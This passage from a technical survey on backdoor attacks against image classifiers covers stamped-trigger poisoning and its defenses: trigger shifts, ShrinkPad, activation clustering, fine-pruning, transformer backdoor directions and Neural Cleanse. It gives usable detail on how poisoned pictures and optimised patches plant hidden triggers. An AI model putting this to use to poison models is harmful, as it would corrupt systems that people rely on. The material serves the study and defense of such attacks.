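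Peinemann and colleagues also reached a success rate of 100% in experiments including MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, their poisoned example is a vector in a random direction that can be much longer than any clean example, rather than a stamped picture. A patch can't be brighter than white, so an attacker who uses one has to make up for its limited strength with more stamped pictures or a larger patch.

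Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate how much stronger a trigger must be when a smaller share of the pictures is poisoned. In a linear model, poisoning a hundredth as many pictures requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can also learn a new feature that detects the trigger, about 3.2 times is enough, because the required strength grows only with the fourth root of 1/share. Their experiments on data modeled on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 agree, but they cover shares of 1% to 36% of one class and use a faint pattern over the whole picture instead of a stamp. Seddik and Seddik offer the result as a mechanism for the findings of Souly and colleagues. It explains them only in part, since the poisoned share in that study fell about 22-fold between the smallest and largest models, and the formula would then require a trigger about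 2.2 times as strong.

The number of classes also matters, because it determines how many genuine pictures the target class has. Fifty poisoned pictures are 1% of a CIFAR-10 class but about 10% of an average person's pictures in the face data. In data with many classes, poisoned pictures can therefore be a very small share of the whole dataset but a large share of the target class, so someone who checks the data class by class has a better chance of finding them.

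Whether a given number is enough can also depend on the size of the model. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, an image network with one million weights never learned the backdoor. With five million, the z-score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others. With 30 million, it was always between 5.1 and 5.9.

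## Moving the stamp after training

In most of the experiments so far, the stamp on the test images matched the stamp in training. Abad and colleagues tried five positions, but tested each model with the stamp in the same place as in training. An attacker cannot count on this match when the stamp is a sticker on a real object, and a defender can deliberately break it. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* therefore tests what happens when the stamp moves or changes color after training. The same group repeats the main results in a shorter paper, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021).

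### Two or three pixels

The experiments applied the BadNets method to CIFAR-10 with two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34. The stamp was a 3×3 square of black and medium-gray pixels in the bottom-right corner. A quarter of the training images had it, far more than such an attack needs. Training programs often pad each picture by four pixels and cut out a random 32×32 piece, which shifts the contents slightly each time. The researchers added the stamp after this step, so it never moved during training.

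With the stamp in its usual corner, the attack success rate was 100%. Moving the stamp by two or three pixels at test time lowered the rate to below 50%. Three pixels are less than 10% of the picture's width, but the stamp itself is only three pixels wide. A sideways shift of two pixels therefore leaves it covering only three of its original nine pixels, and a shift of three leaves it covering none.

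Li and colleagues then left the stamp in place and changed the brightness of its gray pixels from the original 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. Darker grays lowered the success rate sharply, while brighter ones had no significant effect. Li and colleagues draw no general rule, because a stamp's appearance can change in many ways. Contrast is a likely reason for the difference. The stamp's black pixels stay at 0, so darkening the gray ones brings the pattern closer to a plain black square, while brightening them makes it stand out more than it did in training. The linear theory of Flynn and colleagues also predicts that a trigger can fail if it is weaker at test time than in training.

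*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* reports that random shifts in the hue, contrast, brightness and saturation of the whole picture left the success rate of a black-and-white stamp at 100% at every strength tested. Random noise at the highest level cut ResNet-34's accuracy on clean pictures from 94.1% to 36.4%, and the attack still succeeded every time.

### How a network ties a stamp to a place

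A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so moving the stamp by three pixels should move the filters' response by three pixels. The network must therefore pick up the stamp's location in some other way. Training did not discourage this, because the stamp always appeared in the same corner.

One way a network can get information about position is from the zeros that most networks add around the image border. For example, a 3×3 filter whose nine weights are all 1, applied to a picture of uniform brightness 1, outputs 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. A stamp in the corner has zeros next to it on two sides, so the filters that learn it are trained on the stamp and the zeros together. If the stamp moves three pixels inward, ordinary picture content replaces those zeros.

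*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) shows how heavily a network can rely on position. The task was to classify pictures by the order of a red and a green block on a black background, but in the training pictures one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. A small network with ordinary zero padding and no fully connected layers scored 99.8% on test pictures with the same arrangement and 8.4% when the positions did not match. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the network had mostly learned the position instead of the order. A version with wider zero padding, which lets every part of a filter pass over every pixel, did well on both tests.

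Other work also suggests that padding gives networks position information. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020), a VGG network without zero padding did much worse at finding the most prominent object in a picture, a task in which position helps. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) finds that filling the border with zeros gives the network more position information than filling it with mirrored, repeated or wrapped-around pixels.

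Pooling also makes the network sensitive to the stamp's position. If the stamp moves by one pixel, the network's response to it falls into different 2×2 blocks, so the pooled values change as well as their locations. VGG-19 pools five times, so only a shift by a multiple of 32 pixels would keep the stamp aligned with the blocks at every step, and no such shift is possible in an image 32 pixels wide.

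A standard VGG-19 halves the width and height of a 32×32 image five times, which leaves a single cell in the last feature grid. The reason in these experiments is therefore probably not that fully connected layers have separate weights for each cell.

*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) shows that position information survives when a network averages each final grid into one number, as ResNet-34 does, because the network encodes position in which grids are active. If one grid responds only when a stamp is in the lower right, its average still gives the last layer information about the stamp's position. Li and colleagues did not test which of these mechanisms caused the collapse.

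### Flipping, shrinking and padding

If a small shift disables the backdoor, a defender can shift every incoming picture before classifying it. Li and colleagues tested two ways. Flip mirrors the picture from left to right, which moves a stamp from the bottom-right corner to the bottom-left. ShrinkPad shrinks the picture by a few pixels and places it at a random position inside a black frame of the original size. Neither requires clean data, retraining or access to the weights, so both suit someone who only pays to use a model.

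The table gives results in percent for a 3×3 black-and-white stamp, with "deer" as the target class. For comparison, it includes Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse, which repair the model itself.

| Defense | VGG-19, clean accuracy | VGG-19, attack success | ResNet-34, clean accuracy | ResNet-34, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 100 | 94.1 | 100 |
| Flip | 91.0 | 1.1 | 93.6 | 0.8 |
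| ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | not reported | 22.7 | not reported | 14.9 |
| ShrinkPad, 4 pixels | 87.6 | 1.6 | 91.4 | 1.5 |
| Fine-Pruning | 91.3 | 0.7 | 92.1 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse | 83.3 | 0.6 | 91.4 | 0.7 |

The ShrinkPad figures fit the idea that the stamp works only in or very near its original place. A picture shrunk to 30×30 fits into the 32×32 frame in nine positions, one of which puts the stamp back in the corner. If all nine are equally likely, this happens 11% of the time. The measured 15% to 23% is somewhat higher, perhaps because the attack sometimes worked with the stamp one pixel off. With a 4-pixel shrink there are 25 positions, and the chance falls to 4%. The measured rate was even lower, probably because the stamp had shrunk to about 2.6 pixels wide and blurred.

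Flip lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, while ShrinkPad lowered it by 4.3 points on VGG-19 and 2.7 on ResNet-34. The loss from Flip is small here because mirroring a picture of a deer doesn't change its correct label. Flip would suit handwritten digits or "keep left" signs much less well.

Flip also does nothing against a pattern that looks the same in a mirror. Li and colleagues tested such a pattern in an attack that keeps the labels correct. On VGG-19, the attack succeeded 95.6% of the time without a defense, 95.7% with Flip, and 3.7% with the 4-pixel ShrinkPad.

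Both methods add almost no computing time. Neural Cleanse took about 30,000 seconds on VGG-19 and 80,000 on ResNet-34, according to *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*.

The main limit of these defenses is that a model trained with the stamp in varied places does not depend on any one position. Against such a model, Flip and ShrinkPad with 2 or 4 pixels left the attack's success rate at 100%. The rate fell sharply only when ShrinkPad shrank the picture by more than the training had covered. Someone who receives a trained model does not know how the attacker placed the stamps, so these transformations can stop many simple attacks but cannot guarantee safety. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign networks were trained with varied placement, since the signs and their stickers appeared all over the frame.

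Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, still list ShrinkPad as a lightweight baseline among defenses that correct a prediction at test time. They note that methods that clean the picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, can be more accurate but take more computation per picture. They explain that correction matters because a self-driving car, for example, can't discard a suspicious picture of a traffic sign when it still has to act on the sign. ShrinkPad does return a label, but the success rates in the table don't show how often that label is correct.

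### A misplaced stamp in a face recognizer

Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, tested many more changes on one face recognizer, which distinguishes 2,622 people and which another team had backdoored with a square trigger. They transformed the square by itself, then blended it into each face at 70% strength. Their main test set has one picture of each person. With the untransformed square, the attack succeeded on 89% of the pictures and the recognizer identified 10% correctly, compared with about 75% without the trigger.

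For most transformations, the success rate fell steadily as the change grew, and accuracy recovered. Shrinking the square lowered the success rate much more than enlarging it did. Sharpening or blurring its edges had almost no effect. Increasing its contrast or opacity, or moving it toward the middle of the picture, raised the success rate.

The success rate peaked at shifts that were multiples of eight pixels. Pasquini and Böhme suspect that the peaks come from the JPEG format, which stores pictures in blocks of 8×8 pixels. But leaving out the final JPEG step changed the success rate by at most about two percentage points at every shift they tried, so that step is unlikely to be the cause. Pooling could explain the peaks instead. After three pooling steps that each halve the resolution, a shift of eight pixels becomes a shift of exactly one cell, and the square stays aligned with the pooling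 blocks in those steps.

They also removed parts of the square. Removing the outer or bottom-right part did about as much damage as removing the same number of pixels at random, but removing the inner or upper-left part did much more. The upper-left part may matter more because of the picture content it covers.

Changes too slight to see never brought the success rate below 50%. The backdoor in this recognizer therefore tolerated more than those in the CIFAR-10 networks, which failed after a shift of two or three pixels. The size of the stamp probably explains much of the difference, since this recognizer seems to be the one with the 59-pixel square that Wang and colleagues examined. After a shift of three pixels, such a square still covers about 95% of its original position, while a 3×3 stamp covers none of it. It is therefore better to measure a shift against the width of the stamp than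 against the width of the image.

The attack worked better on pictures in which the square did not touch the face. Part of this advantage comes from the faces in these pictures being small and hard to recognize. The original recognizer identified only 54% of them, compared with 97% or more of the others. The backdoored recognizer assigned 32% of them to the target person even without the square.

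Pasquini and Böhme found the same problem in a second model, which estimates a person's age. The attack's success rate never fell below 40%, even when they removed the trigger completely. The model was only about 55% accurate before the attack, and afterward almost all of its mistakes went to the target class. An attack's success rate on a weak classifier therefore has to be compared with how often the classifier assigns clean pictures to the target class. The age model otherwise showed similar patterns, but shifting the square toward the middle did not help the attack, and which part of the square they removed made little difference.

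### Neighboring tiles in a vision transformer

Vision transformers can behave differently. In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a transformer on ImageNet, using as the trigger a random 16×16 pattern that exactly filled one of the 196 tiles into which the network divides an image. They trained with the pattern in the center tile, then tested it in every tile. When the pattern replaced the tile's pixels, as a stamp does, the success rate averaged 99.3% over all tiles, though it was clearly lower in the four corners.

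When they added a fainter pattern to the existing pixels instead, the average was 79.8%. It rose from 67.0% with the weakest pattern they tried to 98.9% with the strongest, which was eight times as strong. An added pattern trained in the top-left tile worked well only in that tile's row and column.

The network's design makes this spread plausible. If the stamp moves by exactly one tile, its new tile has the same contents as its old one did, and only the position code differs.

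Liu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 stamp and tested it at all 900 positions. The average success rate was about 10%, and the attack worked well only at the exact position used in training. This independently confirms the collapse that Li and colleagues found. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with the stamp in the top-left corner, the average success rate was 5.0% with a 3×3 stamp and 7.5% with a 9×9 one. If these averages cover the 10×10 and 30×30 grids of positions shown in the paper, they are equivalent to about 5 and 68 fully successful positions. The larger stamp would then have tolerated larger shifts, as the face recognizer results also suggest.

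The transformer tests moved the pattern only by whole tiles. A shift of three pixels would split it across two or more tiles, and training included no examples split this way. The 99.3% result therefore does not show that the attack on transformers would still work after the small shifts that stopped it on convolutional networks.

The spread also depends on the attack. Liu and colleagues tested a BadNets-style patch of the same 16×16 size on four datasets. It succeeded at least 97.8% of the time in its own tile, but its average over all tiles was only 1.2% on ImageNet, equivalent to working in about two tiles, and at most 14.5% on the other datasets. The reason is unclear, though a patch trained in a corner might spread less than one trained in the center, as the added pattern did. Moving a stamp to another tile may therefore disable the backdoor in one transformer and barely affect it in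 another.

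## How a network learns and stores a stamp

Moving the stamp after training shows which positions a backdoor depends on, but it doesn't show what happens inside the network. Other researchers have tracked the loss on stamped pictures during training, compared the signals that stamped and ordinary pictures produce inside a network, and edited those signals to see whether the backdoor disappears.

### The backdoor comes first

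In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine attacks, including a BadNets-style grid stamp. For each attack, they poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, trained a small residual network on the full set, and plotted the average loss separately for poisoned and clean pictures. The loss was cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the picture's training label. It is zero when p is 1.

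For the stamp and five other attacks, the loss on poisoned pictures was almost zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean pictures fell steadily. The remaining three attacks, none of them a stamp, took longer to reach a low loss, but the network still learned their poisoned pictures faster than the clean ones. Li and colleagues also compared poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10% for the stamp, and found that the loss fell faster at higher rates.

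A stamp is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without the network having to recognize the object. By linking the stamp to the label, the network can fit all 5,000 stamped pictures at once, whereas no single feature does the same for genuine airplanes, which vary in shape, angle and background.

Training also favors the stamp because stamped pictures all push the weights that respond to it in the same direction. At a 10% poisoning rate, a batch of 128 pictures contains about 13 stamped ones, which together push about 13 times as hard as one. If they pushed in unrelated directions, their combined push would be only about √13, or 3.6, times as hard. At a 1% rate, the average batch has just over one stamped picture, which fits the slower fall in loss.

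Li and colleagues mention an earlier study that found the reverse, with networks more accurate on clean pictures early in training. They note that it covered only simple BadNets attacks, but this does not explain the disagreement, because their own curves show that networks learn a BadNets stamp quickly too.

### A filter for pictures that are too easy

A defender who controls training could look for pictures with low loss, but a simple cutoff works badly. The curves show averages, and some poisoned pictures keep a high loss. After about 20 passes, many clean pictures also have a low loss.

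Li and colleagues therefore trained for the first 20 passes with a modified loss:

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss. When it drops below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the label, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. According to Li and colleagues, this keeps the loss on clean pictures from converging, while the loss on stamped pictures falls so fast that the limit doesn't stop it. This explanation seems incomplete, because a limit on each picture separately would push the loss on stamped pictures back up too. It makes more sense if the limit applies to a batch's average loss, which the clean pictures can keep high while the loss on stamped pictures goes to zero.

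After the 20 passes, the defender sets aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss. The table gives the share of these that carried a stamp, at a poisoning rate of 10%. A random choice would give 10%.

| Data | Ordinary loss | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
| German traffic signs | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 12 classes | 21% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the filter finds 500 of the 5,000 stamped pictures. Deleting those 500 and retraining from scratch left the attack success rate at 100%, as expected, since an attack needs few stamped pictures. Li and colleagues instead kept the 500 and trained the network to raise its loss on them in the last 20 passes. This lowered the success rate to 3.0%. Clean accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 85.4% for the backdoored network and 89.1% for one trained on clean data.

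The 500 pictures were enough because all the stamped pictures rely on the same link between stamp and class, so weakening that link for some of them weakens it for all. The method reduced the attack's success rate to 5.0% even when half of the training data carried the stamp.

The filter should work less well against attacks that stamp very few images. If an attacker stamps only 50 CIFAR-10 images, at least 450 of the 500 that the filter sets aside will be clean. The lowest poisoning rate at which Li and colleagues report results for the full defense is 1%, where the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 3.0%.

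### Two groups under one label

By the end of training, the network gives a stamped frog and a genuine airplane the same label, but it may reach that label in different ways. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used this to search a training set without needing any trusted data. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
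2. Run every training picture through it and record the outputs of the last hidden layer, called activations.
3. Sort the recorded activations by class.
4. Compress each picture's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for a few independent signals that together make up the data.
5. Split each class into two groups with k-means, which places two centers so that the pictures lie as close as possible to the nearer one.

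Chen and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a small pattern in the bottom-right corner and the all-to-all rule of BadNets. With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering separated stamped from genuine digits with 99.97% accuracy. The same clustering on raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, worse than the 90% from labelling every picture genuine. The separation therefore comes from what the network has learned and is not obvious in the pictures themselves.

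Chen and colleagues also pasted a Post-it-like image onto pictures of stop signs and relabeled the pictures as speed limit signs. The detection method found every poisoned picture when these made up 15% or 33% of the target class. At 10% or less, the researchers could not plant the backdoor, so they had nothing to detect.

K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests. The one that takes the least compute compares the sizes of the groups. Stamped pictures formed a group about as large as their share of the class, while clean classes usually split more evenly. Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are, from near 0 for overlapping groups to 1 for distinct ones. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect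 group and then use it to classify that group. The new network gives most pictures in a genuine group the label they already have, but gives most pictures in a poisoned group the label of the class they came from.

The table gives results for four classes. The reclassification score is the number of pictures classified under their own label, divided by the number classified under the most common other label. A score below 1 is treated as a sign of poisoning.

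| Class | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | Reclassification, poisoned | Reclassification, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 | 8.92 |
| Digit 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8.35 |
| Speed-limit signs | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 5.83 |

No silhouette cutoff separates all the poisoned classes from the clean ones. Chen and colleagues write that the score was consistently higher for a poisoned class than for the same class without poison, but for warning signs the two scores are equal. Cluster sizes can also be misleading, since the poisoned warning signs split 29 to 71 and the clean digit 4 split 30 to 70. Only reclassification got every case right, and it requires training a second network.

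The size and silhouette tests also assume that the attacker poisoned less than half of the class, because they treat the smaller group as the suspect one. Chen and colleagues report no test with less than 10% of a class poisoned, but in Koffas's experiments on CIFAR-10, 50 mislabeled pictures, or 1% of a class, were enough to plant a backdoor. Giving so small a group its own center may improve the k-means fit only slightly, so k-means may split the genuine pictures instead.

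How well activation clustering works also depends on the type of trigger. When Li and colleagues used it to pick out the most suspicious 1% of CIFAR-10 images, it worked well for BadNets and one other patch attack but poorly for the other four attacks they tried. They describe these four as covering the whole image with complex triggers, and suggest that such triggers produce activations that are hard to tell apart from those of clean images.

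### What the groups reveal about storage

Chen and colleagues think that stamped pictures stand apart because they still resemble the class they came from. In one experiment, they merged 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and relabeled stamped 4s, 5s and 6s as members of it. A plot of the last hidden layer supports their explanation. The stamped digits lay close to clean 4s, 5s and 6s, while the genuine 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separated from one another.

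In this network, the last hidden layer still encoded the identity of a stamped digit, and the output layer assigned a "stamped 4" to the attacker's class. Clustering alone cannot show how much of the gap between clusters comes from the stamp and how much from the digit underneath.

Someone who has the stamped pictures can easily undo the link between the stamp and the attacker's class. Chen and colleagues labeled the pictures correctly and continued training the network on them, which took 14 passes, compared with 80 for training from scratch. When a third of the training data was poisoned, this cut the error on a mix of stamped and clean digits from 31–35% per class to at most 1.6%. Retraining the traffic-sign detector showed that clean pictures are much less useful for this.

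### Pruning neurons that clean pictures leave idle

If some neurons respond only to the trigger, a defender can find them without knowing the trigger, because they are barely active on clean inputs. The pruning of the traffic-sign detector relied on this idea. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues also tested it on a face recognizer whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses and a spoken-digit recognizer whose trigger was a noise pattern. They again removed the least active neurons of the last convolutional layer first.

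As with the signs, the attack success rate held steady at first and then collapsed, while clean accuracy fell only later. In the three networks, the collapse came after Liu and colleagues had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer, so these networks had a lot of idle capacity. Once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%, the success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces and from 77% to 13% for speech.

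A defender who prunes neurons sees only clean accuracy and cannot tell when the backdoor is gone, so the rule for when to stop pruning matters. The backdoor and normal classification are also not guaranteed to use separate neurons. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who expects pruning can get around it, so they added retraining on clean data and called the combination fine-pruning.

Later tests of fine-pruning against stamps on CIFAR-10 disagree sharply. Abad and colleagues tested it on their strongest BadNets attack, which used a poisoning rate of 2% and a green square in the middle of the picture, with sides 8% as long as the picture's. They removed up to 90% of the neurons and then retrained for two passes, a tenth of the original number. At 90%, the backdoor was almost gone, with no noticeable loss of clean accuracy. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* also found that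 fine-pruning brought the attack's success rate below 1%. But Li and colleagues measured success rates after pruning of 99.98% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on their ImageNet classes.

Part of the explanation may be how much each group pruned. Li and colleagues stopped when clean accuracy fell below that of rival defenses, by which point it had dropped 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on ImageNet, and they describe no retraining afterward. If the backdoor collapses suddenly, as it did for Liu and colleagues, a defender who stops slightly too early leaves it almost intact. Another possibility is that clean pictures also activated the neurons that carried the stamp in Li's networks, in which case ranking neurons by clean activity would not find them.

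The Abad experiment combines two treatments, so we cannot tell from its result how much of the backdoor sat in idle neurons. Abad and colleagues also describe the method as removing the most "active" neurons, the opposite of the original, but this is probably a mistake, since removing the most active 90% should ruin clean accuracy. The result is also harder to interpret because most of their networks had frozen filters. Those backdoors must rely on existing filters that happen to respond to a green square, and ordinary pictures may activate the same filters.

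### A direction in a vision transformer

A vision transformer keeps a vector for each tile and one extra vector, the class token, which collects information from the tiles and determines the final answer. Each block reads these vectors and adds to them. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) asked whether the presence of a trigger corresponds to one fixed direction in the space of these vectors.

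They took a set of clean pictures, added the trigger to each, and averaged the change it caused at layer l:

r = average of (activations with trigger − activations without)

They computed this once for the class token alone and once for all tokens together. The computation requires the trigger, which a defender normally does not know, so the study examines how backdoors work but does not offer a practical defense.

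Any trigger that changes the activations will yield some average difference, so the existence of r proves little. The evidence comes from editing the network. Karayalçin and colleagues added r to clean pictures' activations to see whether the network would output the target class, and subtracted it from triggered pictures' activations to see whether the true class would return. They also removed the direction from the weights, with

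W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

where r̂ is the chosen direction scaled to length 1. The second term is the part of each output that points along r̂. They changed the embedding layer and every matrix that writes to the token vectors in this way, so that none of these matrices could write along that direction.

The table gives averages, in percent, over 33 networks in which the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. The networks were trained on three datasets with several kinds of trigger.

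| Edit | Sent to target class | Triggered pictures given true label | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 (triggered pictures) | 2.1 | 82.8 |
| Add r to class token | 67.6 (clean pictures) | – | – |
| Add r to all tokens | 93.7 (clean pictures) | – | – |
| Subtract r from class token | – | 21.3 | – |
| Subtract r from all tokens | – | 53.8 | – |
| Remove direction from weights | 6.7 (triggered pictures) | 64.7 | 82.0 |

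The 93.7% for all tokens is less impressive than it looks because that version of r has separate entries for every tile, so adding it in an early layer is much like pasting an average copy of the stamp into the picture. Removing the direction from the weights is a stricter test, and it destroyed the backdoor in every case except an attack that blends a faint image over CIFAR-100 pictures.

These averages are of little use for judging BadNets stamps on CIFAR-100, because none of those networks reached 90%. In the separate results for those networks at a poisoning rate of 5%, removing the direction cut the success rate from 78.7% to 0. After the removal, 80.7% of stamped pictures got their true label, close to the clean accuracy of 81.8%.

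The same results suggest that the direction carries more than a signal for the stamp, and that the edit also removed part of what the network used to recognize the target class. Karayalçin and colleagues report precision and recall, apparently for the target class on clean pictures. After the edit, recall for that BadNets network fell from 91% to 70% on 100 genuine target pictures. For a network with a different patch trigger, it fell from 90% to 0. These losses barely affect overall accuracy because the target is only one class in a hundred.

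### Stamps reach the class token late

These edits work at different layers for stamps than for triggers spread over the whole picture. For a stamp, the all-token direction works from the earliest layers, while the class-token direction has little effect until later. Karayalçin and colleagues trained two other transformer designs with BadNets and found that steering through the class token worked only in the last few layers. With WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole picture, it worked from about the middle layers. One of the two designs has no class token, so they used the average over all tokens instead.

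One proposed explanation for the difference between warp and stamp triggers is where the network can detect them. A warp leaves small traces in every tile, and the network can detect them in each tile separately. A stamp lies in one or a few tiles, and detecting it depends more on position. Its signal also has to travel from those tiles to the class token before it can affect the prediction.

One of two side experiments that show the same difference is by Karayalçin and colleagues, who looked for backdoors using only the weights. They checked whether the early layers pushed unusually strongly toward one class's output. The check exposed WaNet and another faint trigger but failed completely for patches.

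In the other, they changed the pixels of clean pictures too slightly to see but enough to cause misclassification, then compared the resulting change in activations with r using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For BadNets on CIFAR-100 at a 10% rate, the average similarity for pictures that ended up in the target class was about 0.1 or less at every layer except the last, where it was 0.29. For one of the faint triggers, it was at least 0.8 from the sixth layer on. Tiny changes can therefore imitate a faint trigger inside the network but not a visible stamp. They can often cancel a stamp, though. Similar changes to triggered pictures returned roughly 20% to 50% of them to their original class, and the resulting changes in activations pointed against r in the later layers for every attack.

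### A patch built to excite a neuron

Attackers usually pick a stamp and let training find a way to detect it, as in BadNets. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, instead started from a trained network, picked a neuron inside it, and computed a patch that would excite that neuron. Their attacker has the network's weights but none of its training data.

The attacker first chooses a shape, such as the outline of a logo, and a neuron that pixels inside the shape can easily influence. An optimizer then adjusts the colors of those pixels to raise the neuron's output. In one example, the output rose from 0.1 with a plain logo to 10 with the optimized one. The attacker then retrains only the layers after that neuron, so that a high output leads to the target class. The attacker doesn't have the real training images, so the retraining uses artificial ones computed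 from the network itself.

Liu and colleagues tested this on five networks, including a face recognizer, a speech recognizer and a driving program. On average, the attack worked on 96.6% of stamped inputs from the original data and raised the error on ordinary inputs by 2.35%. So a chain from patch to neuron to class is enough for a working backdoor, even when training doesn't change any layer before the neuron.

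They also report that an arbitrary logo hardly works in this setting because it affects most neurons slightly and none strongly. Retraining then has to enlarge many weights, which disturbs the network's normal behavior. This claim is too strong as a general rule, since Abad and colleagues backdoored a mostly frozen ResNet with plain squares more than 90% of the time. However, they had real training data, and their small squares often failed.

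*Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a later dissertation, describes a scanner that uses the same idea to detect backdoors. The scanner stimulates an inner neuron by different amounts and records how the network's outputs change. Such a scanner should work best when a few neurons carry the backdoor.

### Attention maps that move to the patch

Abad and colleagues used a technique called Grad-CAM to look for the part of the picture that matters most to the network's answer. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score for a class depends on each grid in the last convolutional layer, adds up the grids weighted by those measurements, and shows the result as a heat map over the picture. They applied it to CIFAR-10 networks backdoored with a black square in the top-left corner, at the largest stamp size and highest poisoning rate they tested.

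In GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG, the maps of clean and backdoored networks highlighted the same regions of ordinary pictures. Adding the square moved the backdoored networks' maps to it but did not move the clean networks' maps. The shift was clearest in ResNet and VGG. AlexNet's map covered the whole picture with or without the square, which Abad and colleagues link to its poor performance on the backdoor task.

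The maps confirm that the networks respond to the patch itself and not to a side effect of poisoning, such as a general bias toward the target class. They show less about how the networks store the patch, because a heat map adds up many grids and looks the same whether one of them responds to the square or two hundred do.

### Dedicated neurons, a direction or a spread-out shortcut

These descriptions of a stored backdoor overlap. A layer's output is a list of numbers, and a direction is a list of the same length that gives the change in each number when the stamp appears. The direction corresponds to a dedicated neuron if one entry is large and the rest are near zero, while hundreds of small entries mean the backdoor is spread across the layer. A shortcut could take either form, so the fast fall in loss doesn't show which one the network learned.

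Gu and colleagues found filters and neurons that respond only to the trigger. Together with the pruning results on faces and signs, this suggests that convolutional networks can concentrate the stamp's signal in a small part of a layer. The Trojaning Attack shows that a concentrated signal is enough for a backdoor to work, but there the attacker designed the signal to be concentrated. The failed pruning in Li's networks and the backdoors that Abad and colleagues planted without training new filters are evidence against such concentration.

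The transformer results don't settle how convolutional networks store a stamp. In a convolutional network, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a special role. A transformer's token vectors have no such preferred axes, as Karayalçin and colleagues note, so one would expect a transformer to store the stamp as a direction spread over many entries. The single-neuron account may be right for convolutional networks and the direction account for transformers.

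Researchers could directly test whether a backdoor is concentrated in a few neurons or spread out, using one convolutional network with one stamp. They would rank the neurons by how much the stamp changes their output, remove them one at a time without retraining, and compare the result with removing the average direction. The backdoor is concentrated if five of 512 neurons account for nearly the whole effect, and spread out if it takes half the layer. As a control, they would remove randomly chosen neurons that are equally active. None of these studies made this comparison.

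Testing the all-to-all rule would show whether the direction represents the stamp or the target class. Karayalçin and colleagues studied only single-target attacks, where the two are hard to separate, and the lost recall suggests that their direction mixes them. Under the all-to-all rule, a stamped 3 becomes a 4 and a stamped 7 becomes an 8, so the stamped digits share no target class. If removing one direction still restored the correct label for every stamped digit and did not change the labels assigned to clean digits, the network would have to contain a separate signal for the stamp.

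## Finding the trigger by optimization: Neural Cleanse

Many experiments on how a network stores a stamp needed the stamp itself, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues recover the stamp from the model. The defender has the trained network, a graphics processor and some correctly labeled pictures, but none of the poisoned training data. The defender wants to know whether the network has a backdoor, which class it targets and what the trigger looks like.

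A simpler method is to examine the network's ordinary mistakes, since a backdoor may skew them toward the target class. This happened in the age model that Pasquini and Böhme examined. But in a traffic-sign classifier that Wang and colleagues backdoored, the mistakes consistently did not reveal the target.

### Two observations about distance

If a network has a backdoor for "airplane", adding the same small stamp to every picture is enough to make the network label them all "airplane". In a clean network, a single change that does this for every picture has to be large, because it must outweigh the evidence for frogs, ships and trucks.

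Wang and colleagues express this in two observations. Let δ(i) be the smallest change that makes the model classify pictures of all other classes as class i, and let |T| be the size of the trigger for the target class t.

Observation 1: δ(t) ≤ |T|

Observation 2: δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ the smallest δ(i) among all other classes

δ(t) can't be larger than the trigger, because the trigger is itself a change that sends every picture to t, and δ(t) is the smallest such change. The wide gap to the other classes is an assumption. It holds if the attacker keeps the trigger small to avoid notice and no clean class happens to be easy to reach.

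### The search for a patch

The formula for stamping, x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, lets an optimizer look for the smallest change. For a suspected class t, Wang and colleagues keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the mask m and the pattern Δ to minimize

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean pictures x. Here f is the network and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network assigns the stamped picture to t. |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its entries. For a 4×4 stamp with a mask value of 1 inside and 0 outside, it is 16. On a 32×32 color picture, the optimizer has 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values to adjust.

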